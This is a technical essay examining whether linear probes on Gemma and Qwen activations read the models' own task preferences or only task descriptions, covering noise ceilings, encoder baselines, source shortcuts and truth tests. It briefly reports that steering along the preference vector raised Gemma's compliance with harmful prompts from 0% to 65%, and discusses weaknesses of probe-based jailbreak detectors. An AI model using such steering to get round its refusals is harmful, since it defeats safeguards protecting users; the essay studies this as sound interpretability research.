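A probe that cannot rank tasks within topics can reach a pooled score of at most √S, where S is the share of the variance that topics account for. It could therefore reach 0.834 only if topics accounted for at least 70% of the variance, and Qwen's 0.872 only if they accounted for at least 76%. Shares that large are possible, but they would be surprising for only 14 categories of such varied prompts. If the true shares are lower, both probes must be ranking tasks within left-out topics better than chance.

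A score of 0.834 would also be hard to reach if the probe misplaced many topics badly. Harmful requests are at the bottom of Gemma's ranking, so predicting the average of the other topics for them would greatly lower the pooled correlation.

### How new the left-out topics are

Many of the "topics" in this test are closer to types of task than to subjects. Besides maths, coding and fiction, they include knowledge questions, content generation and persuasive writing, and one subject can appear in several of them. For example, in their lists of each persona's favourite and least favourite tasks, Gilg and colleagues label a request to name three types of renewable energy as a knowledge question and a request to respond to a passage about investing in renewable energy as persuasive writing. A probe trained without knowledge questions can therefore still learn about renewable energy from other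 tasks.

The safety-related labels overlap more seriously. They are harmful requests, security and legal questions, attempts to manipulate the model, and sensitive creative writing. When Gilg and colleagues leave out harmful requests, they still train the probe on the other three, which probably also contain many prompts that the model avoids because they might cause harm. Leaving out all four would be a much better test of whether the probe recognises an unfamiliar kind of objectionable request.

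There are also two leftover categories, one for miscellaneous tasks and one for STRESS-TEST prompts that fit nowhere else. A miscellaneous category has no subject of its own, so leaving it out is probably much like leaving out tasks at random.

The early report charts Gemma's scores for individual topics, but its text only compares them with those of a probe on the base model. The instruct model's probe outperforms the base model's most on harmful requests, security and legal questions, sensitive creative writing, maths and coding.

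The refits without one source also help show what the probe depends on. Gilg and colleagues compare each new weight vector with the original using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random directions in 5,376 dimensions would almost always have a cosine between −0.05 and 0.05.

| Source removed | Approximate share of training tasks | Correlation of new and old utilities | Cosine of new and old directions |
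|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 25% | 0.945 | 0.830 |
| Alpaca | 25% | 0.931 | 0.705 |
| MATH | 25% | 0.935 | 0.748 |
| STRESS-TEST | 15% | 0.974 | 0.801 |
| BailBench | 10% | 0.990 | 0.959 |

Removing BailBench changes the probe's direction least. This is some evidence that the probe doesn't mainly separate obviously harmful requests from everything else, since a probe that did should change a lot when most of those requests are removed. The evidence is limited because BailBench is also the smallest source, and WildChat and STRESS-TEST contain objectionable requests too.

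When the probe is trained without Alpaca, its direction is about 45 degrees from the original. The two directions are far closer than chance, but the change is substantial for a probe that still has three quarters of its training data. Some of the change may come from having fewer examples, or from the utilities, which Gilg and colleagues refitted without comparisons involving Alpaca tasks. Removing 1,000 tasks at random would show how much. It is also unclear how much the change affects predictions, since two probes with different directions can still make similar predictions if the activations vary little along the directions on which they disagree.

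### How much of the error is noise in the utilities

No probe could reach a correlation of 1 in these tests, because the utilities come from a limited number of choices that vary from run to run. In the early report, three more runs with different random seeds gave utilities that correlated at 0.94 with the originals.

This figure gives a ceiling for the probe. Suppose that

fitted utility = stable utility + error

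and that the errors are independent between runs, unrelated to the stable utilities and equally large in each run. Two runs then have only the stable part in common, so their correlation equals the stable part's share of the variance, 0.94. A perfect probe would predict the stable utility exactly, but researchers would still score it against the fitted utilities from a single run. Its correlation with them would be √0.94, or about 0.97, for the same reason that a probe predicting only topic averages reaches √S.

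The best possible score is 0.97, so Gemma's 0.86 on familiar topics is 0.11 below it. If the test utilities had no errors, the probe would score an estimated 0.89 or so on familiar topics and about 0.85 on left-out ones (each score divided by 0.97). The drop between the two is still about 0.04, so noise in the test utilities does not explain it.

Noise also does not explain why Gemma scores lower than Qwen. If the utilities in the later study are about as stable as those in the early one, Gemma's corrected score on familiar topics is 0.89, still well below Qwen's uncorrected 0.943. Qwen's noise ceiling is unknown because the repeated runs were all on Gemma.

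The ceiling on a probe's correlation is lower within a single topic. The errors make up 6% of the total variance, and nearly all of that stays within topics, because averaging over many tasks removes most of the error from the topic averages. If half of the total variance lies within topics, 44 of those 50 percentage points are stable, and a perfect probe could reach √(44/50), or 0.94. If only a quarter does, the ceiling drops to √(19/25), or 0.87. A within-topic correlation of 0.6 would therefore be better than it looks, but still well below the ceiling.

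The ceiling accounts only for errors that vary between runs. Every run used the same prompt template, so if the template's phrasing leads Gemma to favour some tasks, that effect recurs in every run and counts as part of the stable utility. A probe at the ceiling would perfectly predict preferences as measured with this template, but asking in another way might give different utilities.

### GPT-OSS and the safety topics

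The early report also applies the method to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The best probe, at layer 18, reached a correlation of 0.915 on held-out tasks, compared with 0.864 for Gemma. The report lists 10,000 pairwise comparisons, but this is probably a mistake for 10,000 tasks. If there were 10,000 tasks, 10,000 comparisons would allow only two per task on average, too few to produce utilities that any probe could predict so well.

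The probe scored high overall but did poorly on topics related to safety. It predicted choices on these topics better when they were left out of its training data than when they were included. This is surprising because training on examples from a topic should normally improve predictions on that topic, or at worst make no difference.

Gilg attributes the low scores to GPT-OSS often refusing to choose. Refusal rates were about 35% for harmful requests, 34% for security and legal questions, and 26% for attempts to manipulate the model. He suggests that these refusals probably made the utilities inaccurate, so including these topics in training added noise. If so, the low scores reflect bad measurements and do not show that the probe generalises poorly.

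The explanation is plausible, but missing choices alone may not be enough. If refusals removed 35% of a task's comparisons at random, a task with 15 comparisons would keep about 10, and the error in its utility would grow by only about a quarter. The error would grow more if the model refused mainly when both options were harmful. A harmful task would then lose the comparisons that distinguish it from other harmful tasks and keep those against harmless tasks, which the model nearly always prefers. The method for selecting pairs would make this worse because it favours pairs with similar utilities, so it would often pair harmful tasks with each other.

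Errors in the utilities could make training on a topic counterproductive only if they were large and erratic. If refusals shifted the utilities of harmful tasks consistently, a probe trained on those tasks would learn the distortion and score better on test tasks that shared it. Large, erratic errors can hurt ridge regression's predictions because it gives every training task equal weight, however uncertain its utility is.

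The result might also come from chance differences in small topics, or from something specific to how GPT-OSS represents requests it might refuse. Repeating the comparisons for the safety topics alone would help to show whether the problem lies in the probe or in the utilities it was tested on. If the new utilities barely correlated with the old ones within each topic, no probe could have predicted them well, and the test would be weak evidence about how the probe handles harmful requests. Close agreement would point to a problem with the probe. Safety researchers most need it to work on these topics.

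## Does the probe read preference, or only what the task is about?

Gemma's probe reaches a correlation of about 0.83 on left-out topics, but it could do this by reading nothing except descriptive properties of the tasks. Suppose that in every topic a task's utility is roughly

definiteness − 2 × harm

where definiteness (whether the task has a clear right answer) and harm both run from 0 to 1. If the activations contain a direction for each property, a probe trained without harmful requests can still learn both weights from coding, maths and security questions. It would then give a phishing request with a definiteness of 0.2 and a harm of 0.9 a score of −1.6, which puts it near the bottom, where it belongs.

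This model could represent harm and definiteness separately and combine them only when choosing between two tasks, without representing how favourable the phishing request is. To test how well a probe can predict preferences from only what the task is about, researchers fit the same kind of probe to a representation of the text from another model that plays no part in the choices.

### Replacing the small encoder

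A text encoder turns a passage into one list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. In *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gilg fitted one probe to the output of a small encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and another to base Gemma. Base Gemma is the pre-trained model that Google then trained into an assistant, called the instruct model. Gilg tested how well all the probes predicted the instruct model's utilities on left-out topics.

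| Source of the probe's inputs | r, left-out topics | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.35 | 12% |
| Base Gemma | 0.63 | 40% |
| Instruct Gemma | 0.82 | 67% |

Gilg took the encoder's 0.35 to mean that the content of a task explains "some but not most of the preference signal".

A commenter on the early report objected that the comparison was unfair because MiniLM has only 22 million parameters. Gemma has more than a thousand times as many. MiniLM's output may leave out descriptive properties that Gemma's activations include, such as how hard a maths problem is, or whether an innocent-looking question about bank accounts is preparation for fraud. The commenter suggested Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a much larger encoder from Alibaba. Gilg agreed and ran the test. The new encoder scored almost as high as base Gemma, with a similar pattern across topics.

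With the better encoder, content explains somewhat less than 40% of the variance instead of 12%, and the instruct probe's advantage over the encoder shrinks from 55 percentage points to perhaps 30. Nothing about Gemma changed between the two comparisons, so an even better encoder might shrink the advantage again. The remaining gap shows that a weighted sum predicts the utilities better from Gemma's activations than from this particular encoder's output.

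Gemma's early layers provide another rough baseline. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe at layer 2, where the model has done only a small part of its processing, reaches a correlation of about 0.6. The score then climbs smoothly to a plateau in the middle layers, and no evaluative direction suddenly appears at any layer. The probes were tested on new tasks from familiar topics, so topic recognition may account for much of the 0.6. A probe that output only each topic's average would reach 0.6 if differences between topics made up 36% of the variance in preferences.

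### The encoder's larger losses on left-out topics

Gilg and colleagues use the larger encoder as the baseline for both Gemma and Qwen. Each model's own probe beats this baseline in both pairwise accuracy and correlation, and the lead is wider on left-out topics. They plot the encoder's scores but don't state them in the text. For Gemma, the forum result suggests a lead of around 0.2 on left-out topics.

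The wider lead of Gemma's probe is evidence that the encoder's probe relies more on cues specific to each topic. For example, the encoder's probe might learn that words about explosives go with low utilities, which helps little with tax fraud. Gemma's probe evidently uses something that carries over better, but this could still be a description of the task. If a model represented both explosives and tax fraud with one direction for "could hurt somebody", a probe that read this direction would generalise well even if the direction had nothing to do with what the model favours.

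Part of the wider lead may also be an artefact of pooling, which lowers the scores of weak probes more because their predictions stay close to the training average. In the earlier example of 14 equal topics, leaving out one whose average is 1 above the overall average lowers the training average by 0.08. A probe that covers 80% of the distance from the training average to the topic's true average then predicts 0.78 for the topic, instead of the 0.80 it would predict without the shift. A probe that covers 20% of the distance predicts 0.14 instead of 0.20, a loss of almost a third. The encoder is the weaker probe, so pooling probably lowers its score more.

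### Why the encoder is not purely descriptive

The encoder's score is a poor dividing line between the part of the utilities that description explains and the part above it that reflects valuation, because researchers train the encoder's probe on the utilities too. The encoder produces its numbers without any information about Gemma's choices, but ridge regression then picks the combination of those numbers that best predicts what Gemma chooses. The resulting probe estimates Gemma's preferences, even if all its inputs describe the text.

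The encoder's features may not be purely descriptive either. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that evaluative features may help in modelling language generally, so an encoder could contain some. People rarely write about poisoning a neighbour in a neutral tone, and an encoder trained on large amounts of human writing will probably reflect their disapproval. Some of its features could therefore represent what people in general consider good or bad.

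Gilg and colleagues paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and compared scores at the end of the user's message. The encoder's probe separated the two groups more clearly than Gemma's preference vector did, and it was also competitive at separating true statements from false ones. Separating harmful requests from harmless ones is therefore not evidence that a probe reads the model's own valuation. Gilg and colleagues base their argument on how the scores change when the model plays a different persona, where the encoder fails to reproduce the clearest change.

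### Why the instruct model beats its base model

Base Gemma is a closer comparison than any encoder because it shares the instruct model's architecture, size and pre-training. The difference between 0.63 and 0.82 must come from the later training or from how Gilg took the readings. Performance also drops much more for the base model's probe than for the instruct model's when the training data leaves out the test topic.

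One explanation is that the instruct model represents how favourable a task is to it, and the base model does not. This fits what the probes are trained to predict, which is utilities based on the instruct model's choices. The gap is also largest on safety-related topics, maths and coding, which the early report describes as known focuses of post-training.

But the instruct model's activations might just describe tasks better. Training a model to refuse some requests and help with similar ones should sharpen its representation of how they differ, and training on maths and coding should sharpen its representation of how hard a problem is. This explanation predicts the largest gaps on the same topics. The large encoder scores almost as well as base Gemma and has a similar pattern across topics, which suggests that a probe can reach about that score from general knowledge of language, and that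 assistant training accounts for the rest of the instruct model's score. It doesn't show whether assistant training adds valuation or a sharper description of the task.

Gilg also read the two models at different tokens, the instruct model at the special token that opens its turn and the base model at the last token of the prompt. That last token could be a question mark, a digit or part of a word, and the vector there has to help predict the text that follows. The token's embedding also varies between tasks, which adds differences unrelated to preference. The instruct model's special token is the same for every task, so its embedding adds only a constant.

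Gilg raised this problem when a commenter asked about the base model's readings. He wrote that post-training might only be teaching the model to gather information at the tokens around the end of the user's turn. He planned to average the activations over the whole prompt, but thought the instruct model could still do better for a mundane reason like this. The commenter agreed that comparing base and instruct models probably couldn't distinguish a better representation of the task from access to the model's own preferences.

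Later results on instruct Gemma make the gathering explanation more plausible. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe on the average over the task's own tokens did visibly worse than probes at the three tokens around the end of the user's turn. If the choice of token matters this much in the base model too, it explains some of the base model's deficit. Gilg and colleagues do not report a base-model probe, so how much it explains is unknown.

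They also tested what the end-of-turn token does when Gemma chooses between two tasks. They ran each pair in both orders, copied the end-of-turn activations from one run into the other, and checked whether Gemma's choice now matched the copied activations. Copying at all layers reversed the choice in 56.9% of 9,611 cases. When they copied one layer at a time, the effect was close to zero up to layer 24, above half from layers 28 to 34, and close to zero again at layer 35.

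Some of the copied information was only a position, such as "the task in slot B". In a follow-up on 200 cases, the copied activations reversed about 84% of choices when both prompts contained the same tasks, and still reversed about 31% when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks. The rest of the effect apparently depends on which tasks were in the original prompt. So instruct Gemma gathers information at this token that helps determine its choice, which fits both the valuation and gathering explanations. However, the probe learns from single-task prompts, where the model has no choice to store, so the experiment does not show that the probe reads the same information.

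These explanations do not exclude one another. A fair comparison would probe both models at matched token positions, for example by adding the same neutral closing phrase to every task. If the gap nearly disappeared, the choice of token would explain most of it. If the gap remained, valuation and better description would both still be possible explanations.

### Why a base model predicts an assistant's preferences

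A correlation of 0.63 is also surprisingly high for a base model, which has not been trained to be an assistant. Gilg found this awkward because he links evaluative representations to robust agency, a possible basis for moral status, and a base model is not a plausible candidate for such agency. The early report offers two explanations.

The first is that any agency belongs to the characters the model simulates. During pre-training, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of authors and characters, and to do this well it may need to represent what the current character values. Assistant training could then reuse these representations for the assistant character. On this account, the base model has real evaluative representations, but they belong to whichever character it is playing.

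The second account is that the base model has only complex descriptive features that happen to correlate with what an assistant values. Gilg compares this to an organism that represents "this action leads to food", which would closely track what is good for the organism without being an evaluation. Assistant training might later make such features evaluative by connecting them to choices.

The two accounts predict different effects of context. If the base model represents what its current character values, then placing the same task in a conversation with a helpful assistant should improve the probe's predictions of the assistant's utilities, and placing it in a conversation with a criminal should make them worse. If the probe reads only fixed descriptive features of the task, its predictions should change much less. The large encoder's score slightly favours the descriptive account, because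 it is close to base Gemma's even though the encoder doesn't continue the text as any character.

### Control tasks

Researchers probing earlier language models for grammar also worried that a probe's score might reflect something else. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training a second probe on random labels, where each word in the vocabulary keeps the same label wherever it occurs. A probe can predict these labels only by memorising which word has which label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may be relying on memorisation.

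The equivalent for preferences would be to give each topic a random number and train a probe to predict it. Under a random split, the probe would probably do well, because activations make it easy to tell maths from fiction, and its score would show how well a probe can do by recognising topics alone. The control probe has to fail on a topic left out of training, because that topic's number is unrelated to the others. A leave-one-topic-out test therefore already excludes the kind of memorisation that this control would detect. Neither method excludes the possibility that the probe reads a general descriptive property, such as harm, instead of preference.

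Controlling for those properties requires meaningful labels. Researchers could have people rate every task for harmfulness, difficulty and tedium, remove from the utilities whatever these ratings predict, and test whether the preference probe still predicts the remainder on left-out topics. If it doesn't, that would suggest the probe detects little beyond these properties. A positive result would be harder to interpret, because the ratings might have missed a descriptive property that affects the model's preferences.

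Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, later also measured how easily a probe learns. They score a representation by the length of the message needed to transmit the labels to somebody who already has the activations. Random labels need a long message even if a probe can eventually memorise them. A simple version for preferences would compare how many training tasks the instruct, base and encoder probes need to reach the same correlation. This would be a finer comparison than final scores alone, but a model that better represents what the tasks are about would still have an advantage.

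### Testing two models on each other's preferences

Another model's preferences would be a better control than random numbers or human ratings. They would be measured on the same tasks with the same method, and they are probably about as complex as the preferences of the model under study. The commenter who discussed the base model with Gilg proposed a similar test and tentatively cited a paper on introspection, *Looking Inward* by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024).

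Binder and colleagues fine-tuned one language model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from the same kind of data. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, but only on simple tasks. They take this as evidence that the first model has some access to facts about itself that its training data did not supply.

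For preference probes, researchers would use two models, A and B, and fit four probes, one for each combination of activations and utilities. If A's activations simply describe tasks better, they should predict both models' utilities better than B's activations do. If each model's activations contain its own preferences, each should have an advantage in predicting its own. Invented scores for the two cases might look like this:

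| Activations | Utilities | A describes tasks better | Each model represents its own preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| B | A | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| A | B | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| B | B | 0.70 | 0.84 |

A useful summary is the sum of the two scores for a model's own utilities minus the sum of the two crossed scores. It is 0 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. The commenter suggested checking only that A's activations predict A's utilities better than they predict B's, and better than B's activations predict A's. Adding the fourth probe, which predicts B's utilities from B's activations, matters because some models' utilities are easier to predict than others'. For example, Qwen's probe scores higher than Gemma's on both familiar and left-out topics, and this difference alone could make a crossed score look good or bad.

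The existing baselines can fill only the top two rows, because an encoder makes no choices and a base model does not have preferences in the way an assistant does. Those rows are identical in both cases, so the gap between instruct Gemma and these baselines, however large, cannot show which case is true.

Gilg replied that he would try a version of the test with models that differ enough. He had already pointed out that models tend to have similar preferences, which makes it hard to draw strong conclusions from another model's activations. If two models' utilities correlated at 0.90, and each set correlated at 0.94 with a repeat of itself, as Gemma's did, the correlation between the models without noise would be about 0.96. Only about 8% of the variance in either set would then be stable preference that the other model does not share, and any effect would have to appear in that 8%. Researchers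 could choose models trained to behave differently, or concentrate on tasks where the two disagree.

Gilg and colleagues do not report testing whether a model's activations predict its own choices better than another model's activations would, although they have probes and utilities for both Gemma and Qwen. Their closest experiments apply a probe from one model to fine-tuned versions of the same model, which tests whether the probe's direction still works after further training.

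Even if probes predicted each model's choices clearly better from its own activations than from another model's, they might still be reading what the task is about. Developers train their models on different rules about what to refuse, so each model may learn its own categories of request. A direction for "covered by this developer's rules on medical advice" describes the task, but it would predict that model's choices better than anything in a competitor's activations.

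## What else can make a probe look more general than it is?

Leaving a topic out of training prevents the probe from learning cues that work only on that topic, such as the look of mathematical notation. An experiment by Gilg and colleagues suggests that Gemma's activations contain many such cues. They repeatedly removed the probe's direction from the activations and fitted a new probe to what was left. On new tasks from familiar topics, the later probes did almost as well as the first. On left-out topics, the correlation collapsed once the first direction was gone, so the later probes must have relied mostly on cues specific to their training topics.

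The collapse doesn't show that the first direction represents preference, or even a single property. In the earlier example, utility was definiteness − 2 × harm. If the activations store the two properties along perpendicular directions, and both vary independently and by the same amount, removing the first direction leaves 2 × definiteness + harm. This combination is uncorrelated with utility, so the second probe would fail on new topics here too.

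### Properties that every topic shares

A probe that detects harm can score well on any topic that mixes harmful and harmless requests. Other properties could have the same effect if they consistently correlate with utility across topics.

| Property | Why it might track utility on every topic | A check that would expose it | Results for preference probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | Models avoid harmful requests, which can concern any subject | Correlation among harmless tasks only | Not reported |
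| Expected refusal | A model may pick the task it will not refuse | Correlation among tasks the model always completes | Indirect evidence from steering |
| Sentiment | Acceptable requests tend to have more pleasant wording | Gloomy tasks that the model favours, such as writing a tragedy | Not reported |
| Difficulty | A model may favour tasks it can do well | Correlation among tasks of similar difficulty | Not reported |
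| Length | Longer prompts may ask for more work or give more detail | Correlation among prompts of similar length | Not reported |

A single property could explain the whole result only if it correlated very strongly with both the probe's scores and the utilities. If the scores and utilities are related only through that property, their correlation is the product of its correlations with each. For Gemma's correlation of 0.83 on left-out topics, both would have to be about 0.91, which is very unlikely for length.

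Harmfulness could come closer. Suppose that a fifth of the tasks are harmful, and that their average utility is 3 standard deviations below that of the others, where the standard deviation is the spread inside each group. Harmlessness alone then has a correlation of 0.77 with utility. Researchers can remove its influence with a partial correlation:

partial r = (r − r₁r₂) / √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

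Here r is the correlation between the probe's scores and the utilities, and r₁ and r₂ are the property's correlations with the scores and with the utilities. If r = 0.83 and r₁ = r₂ = 0.77, the partial correlation is 0.58. So even a strong effect of harm would leave much of the probe's success unexplained, although difficulty, sentiment and other properties could together explain more of it.

Expected refusal is harder to separate from preference, because refusing a task is a way to avoid it. Gilg and colleagues found that adding the preference vector to Gemma's activations raised its compliance with harmful prompts from 0% to 65%, which connects the vector to refusal. They argue that the vector is not simply a refusal direction, because subtracting it does not always cause a refusal, and adding it led Gemma at least once to turn down a task as beneath it. These experiments only indirectly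 test how much the probe's predictions depend on refusal. A more direct test would measure how well the predictions correlate with preference among tasks that Gemma never refuses.

Another approach is to trace a probe's score back to the parts of the model that produce it. Palit, Draye and colleagues did this in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) for probes that detect toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness in two small models. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off the features that fed only the toxicity probe cut its average score from 103 to 41 without changing the next word the model produced. The same method could show whether a preference probe's score comes from features for harm, length or a certain style of prompt.

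### True and false statements

Gilg and colleagues also tried their probes on material that had little in common with the training tasks. They took 500 true and 500 false statements from CREAK, a collection of commonsense claims, and kept only those that both models judged correctly all three times. Each statement appeared either in a prompt asking the model to say it or as the model's own answer to a question.

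The reported separation, measured as Cohen's d, was about 1.9 on Gemma and 1.27 on Qwen. Cohen's d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, comparing the scores of one true and one false statement would identify the true one about 91% of the time with the Gemma probe and about 82% with the Qwen probe.

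The probe's scores follow whether a statement is true, but Gilg and colleagues do not report testing whether the models would choose to say a true statement over a false one. An assistant trained to be accurate may prefer saying true things. If so, the probe picked up this preference without being trained on it, which might show that it generalises broadly. The text-encoder baseline was competitive on this test too.

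Alternatively, models may have a general good–bad axis on which "true" and "pleasant" both count as good. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, report such an axis in Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. They asked the model to support or oppose 175 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and found the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28, this direction accounted for 26.3% of the variance, and the activations' positions along it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's answers.

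Lu and colleagues then applied the direction to other material. Its readings had a correlation of 0.964 with those of an axis fitted to judgements of positive and negative words, and 0.995 with an axis fitted to true and false claims about letter order. They call the direction the valence-assent axis because it covers both what is good and what the model agrees with.

Correlations this high do not prove that the axes point the same way. Suppose activations have two entries, each near 1 for true statements and near −1 for false ones, and each varying independently around those values with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two entries are perpendicular directions, but their readings have a correlation of 0.99 because both separate the same two groups. The more informative result is that a direction found with value statements separates true from false claims about the alphabet at all.

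Steering results also support this. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations along the axis, the model judged news headlines as more positive or more negative. It also gave wrong answers to factual questions and invented arguments to defend those answers, such as that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet.

All of these tasks require a verdict, though, so the axis may mostly represent being about to say yes. Pushing along the axis changed choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" but had no significant effect on choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana". This counts against that explanation but doesn't rule it out, because "correct" is close in meaning to "yes". The preference probe reads activations before the model is asked any such question, but at a point where the model is about to accept or refuse a request, so a signal for assent could raise its scores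 too.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg, 2026) summarises a study in which Anthropic researchers identified 171 internal representations of emotion concepts, such as curiosity and desperation, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These representations track how positive or negative a conversation is and influence what the model writes. If Gemma has similar representations, a probe could predict many utilities from the emotional tone of a request.

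If a probe tracks a general good–bad axis, it can still predict the model's choices as long as the tasks the model favours are also the good ones. Where they differ, its score would be a misleading measure of what the model favours. A simple test would vary truth and pleasantness independently. For example, "Influenza killed millions of people in 1918" is true but unpleasant, while "Nobody died of influenza in 1918" is false but pleasant. If the pleasant statements in such pairs scored higher, the probe would be responding to tone, whereas higher scores for the true statements would mean that tone could not explain the CREAK result.

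Gilg and colleagues argue on other grounds that their probes do not measure general "task-goodness". They prompted Gemma to play several characters, trained a probe on one character's preferences, and applied it to activations from another. After they controlled for the second character's utilities, the probe's predictions still correlated with the first character's utilities, at 0.67 on average. They reason that a shared goodness direction would have left almost no correlation.

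A positive partial correlation between the probe's scores and one character's utilities, controlling for a second character's, does not show that the probe reads the first character's own tastes. Suppose each character's utilities are the sum of general goodness and an independent taste of equal variance, and the probe reads only goodness. The partial correlation would still be 0.58, because the second character's utilities measure goodness imperfectly and controlling for them does not fully remove it.

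A comparison with the Assistant, the character Gemma plays by default, is better evidence. With the same control, the predictions' correlation with the Assistant's utilities averaged only 0.29. If the probes all read one fixed goodness score, their predictions should not match their own training characters' utilities so much more closely. The probes evidently pick up something specific to each character, but general goodness could still be a large part of the signal. The comparison also leaves out probes trained on the Assistant's preferences, the kind used in the test on left-out topics.

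### Sources and formats that cut across topics

The tasks come from five collections, most of which contribute to several topics. When fiction is left out, the probe still trains on other tasks from WildChat and Alpaca. It could learn to recognise each collection's prompts and how high their utilities usually are, then use this to predict the utilities of the fiction tasks.

A prompt's wording can reveal its source. Gilg and colleagues list each character's most and least preferred tasks, and all eight harmful requests listed begin with "How do I", "How can I" or "What". Many of the harmless tasks begin with a command such as "Write" or "Generate". If BailBench's prompts under other safety labels share the harmful requests' phrasing, the probe can learn to give such prompts low scores even when harmful requests are left out of training.

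Detectors for malicious prompts show how large this effect can be. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 18 datasets of jailbreaks, hidden instructions, harmful requests and ordinary prompts, about 105,000 prompts in all. With random folds, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.6% of the time. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, this fell to 91.2%, so the share of wrongly ordered pairs rose from about 1 in 250 to 1 in 11. Across four models, including Gemma-3-27B, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

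Separate classifiers identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy using the activations, and with 96.6% accuracy using features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. To find features that served as shortcuts, Fomin divided each feature's weight after removing each dataset by its weight in the full classifier, and kept the smallest ratio. A feature whose weight is 0.50 in the full classifier but 0.05 without a collection of emails has a ratio of 0.1, which suggests that it mainly detects emails. Between 28% and 44% of the most important features failed this test, depending on the model. Adversarial training, reweighting and other standard remedies did not close the gap.

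David and colleagues used 29 datasets and five kinds of probe, and found drops at least as large. The probes' accuracy fell from above 99% to between 77% and 81%. The two studies are not independent, because Fomin is an author of both.

Preference probes should be less exposed to this problem because utilities vary within every source. In Fomin's test, 11 of the 17 datasets (after he merged two) were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could classify their prompts just by recognising the dataset. But Fomin also found an average gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that mixed both kinds of prompt, so the problem also occurs when sources contain both labels.

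The closest check in the preference work was to refit the probe five times, leaving out a different source each time. The new directions had cosines between 0.705 and 0.959 with the original. This resembles Fomin's ratio applied to the whole weight vector at once, and it also measures stability rather than prediction. Even at 0.959, the new direction has a part perpendicular to the original that is about 30% as long as the part they share. The removed tasks are the most likely to differ along that part, since their removal was the only reason the direction changed. The BailBench refit could therefore keep almost the same direction and still misjudge BailBench's own tasks.

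Gilg and colleagues could test this by applying each refitted probe to the source excluded from its training data. A stricter test would exclude both a topic and a source, such as testing on WildChat's fiction after training on neither WildChat nor fiction. They also mention treating the source as a confound in "residualisation", which normally means subtracting what can be predicted from the source alone, but they do not say how this affected the probe's score.

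### Labels, near-duplicates and settings

Wrong topic labels can leave some of a left-out topic's tasks in the training set. The two models that labelled the tasks agreed on 88.2% of those for which both used a shared label, so agreement over all the tasks may be lower. An average topic has about 290 of the 4,000 training tasks. If maths were that size and a tenth of its tasks were mislabelled, about 30 would remain in training when maths is left out. They could help the probe place maths tasks at roughly the right level, although 30 tasks among 3,700 would probably not have a large effect. Researchers could repeat the test without the tasks on which the two labellers disagree.

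Near-duplicate prompts are a more serious concern, because they can remain even when the labels are correct. In the same list of favourite tasks, four prompts begin with "give me a response to" followed by a quoted passage. At least one is labelled persuasive writing and at least two are labelled content generation, so when persuasive writing is held out, the probe can still train on prompts from the same template. Fomin checked his datasets for near-duplicates. Gilg and colleagues do not describe such a check, but they prevent another kind of leak by measuring training and test utilities in separate runs on separate tasks.

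Choosing the layer, token and ridge penalty on a random split can also inflate the result, but the effect is probably small. With 1,000 tasks, a correlation of 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.01. If ten equally good settings had independent errors, the best would score about 0.015 above its true value on average. Neighbouring layers make similar errors, so the actual inflation should be smaller. Changing the penalty also barely affected Gemma's score.

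The same choice could instead make the probe look worse on new topics, since the best setting on familiar data may not be the best elsewhere. In Fomin's tests, no layer or token worked best on every left-out dataset. On one dataset, accuracy was 65% at the last token before the model's answer and 43% at the last token of the user's message. On another, the figures were 29% and 71%, respectively. So although the three candidate tokens gave almost equal scores on Gemma with familiar topics, they may not do so on new ones.

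### What a high-dimensional representation makes easy

A probe may succeed simply because the activations have so many entries. Kutluozen and colleagues, whose simulations showed that a wide network with random weights can pass a probe test, also propose ways to detect this. They contrast a "linear world model", in which most of the variation in the activations comes from the probed variables, with a "kernel machine", in which the network turns its input into many complicated features. A probe can find the variables among these features even though the variables account for little of the variation.

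Their main test runs the probe backwards and predicts the activations from the variables. If the activations are f = Az + μ + ε, where z holds the variables, A is a matrix, μ is a constant and ε is everything uncorrelated with z, then

reverse R² = variance of Az / (variance of Az + variance of ε)

where each variance is the sum over all entries. Suppose that one entry of a 100-entry vector equals the utility and that the other 99 are unrelated to it but vary just as much. A probe predicts utility perfectly, but the reverse R² is only 0.01.

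The reverse score for a single variable also cannot exceed the share of variance along the direction in which the activations vary most. For the axis reported by Lu and colleagues, that limit is 0.263. The model's answers explain about 80% (0.892²) of the variation along that direction, so their reverse score is at least roughly 0.21. By this measure the model's answers dominate its activations, but the prompts in that experiment had the same format and differed mainly in the statement to judge.

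Kutluozen and colleagues applied their tests to image models, using cartoon scenes with known positions for each person and animal. For DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, an ordinary probe explained 88% of the variance in the positions. The reverse score was only 0.18, compared with 0.02 for an untrained copy of the network. They conclude that training adds real structure but that the positions take up a modest share of the representation.

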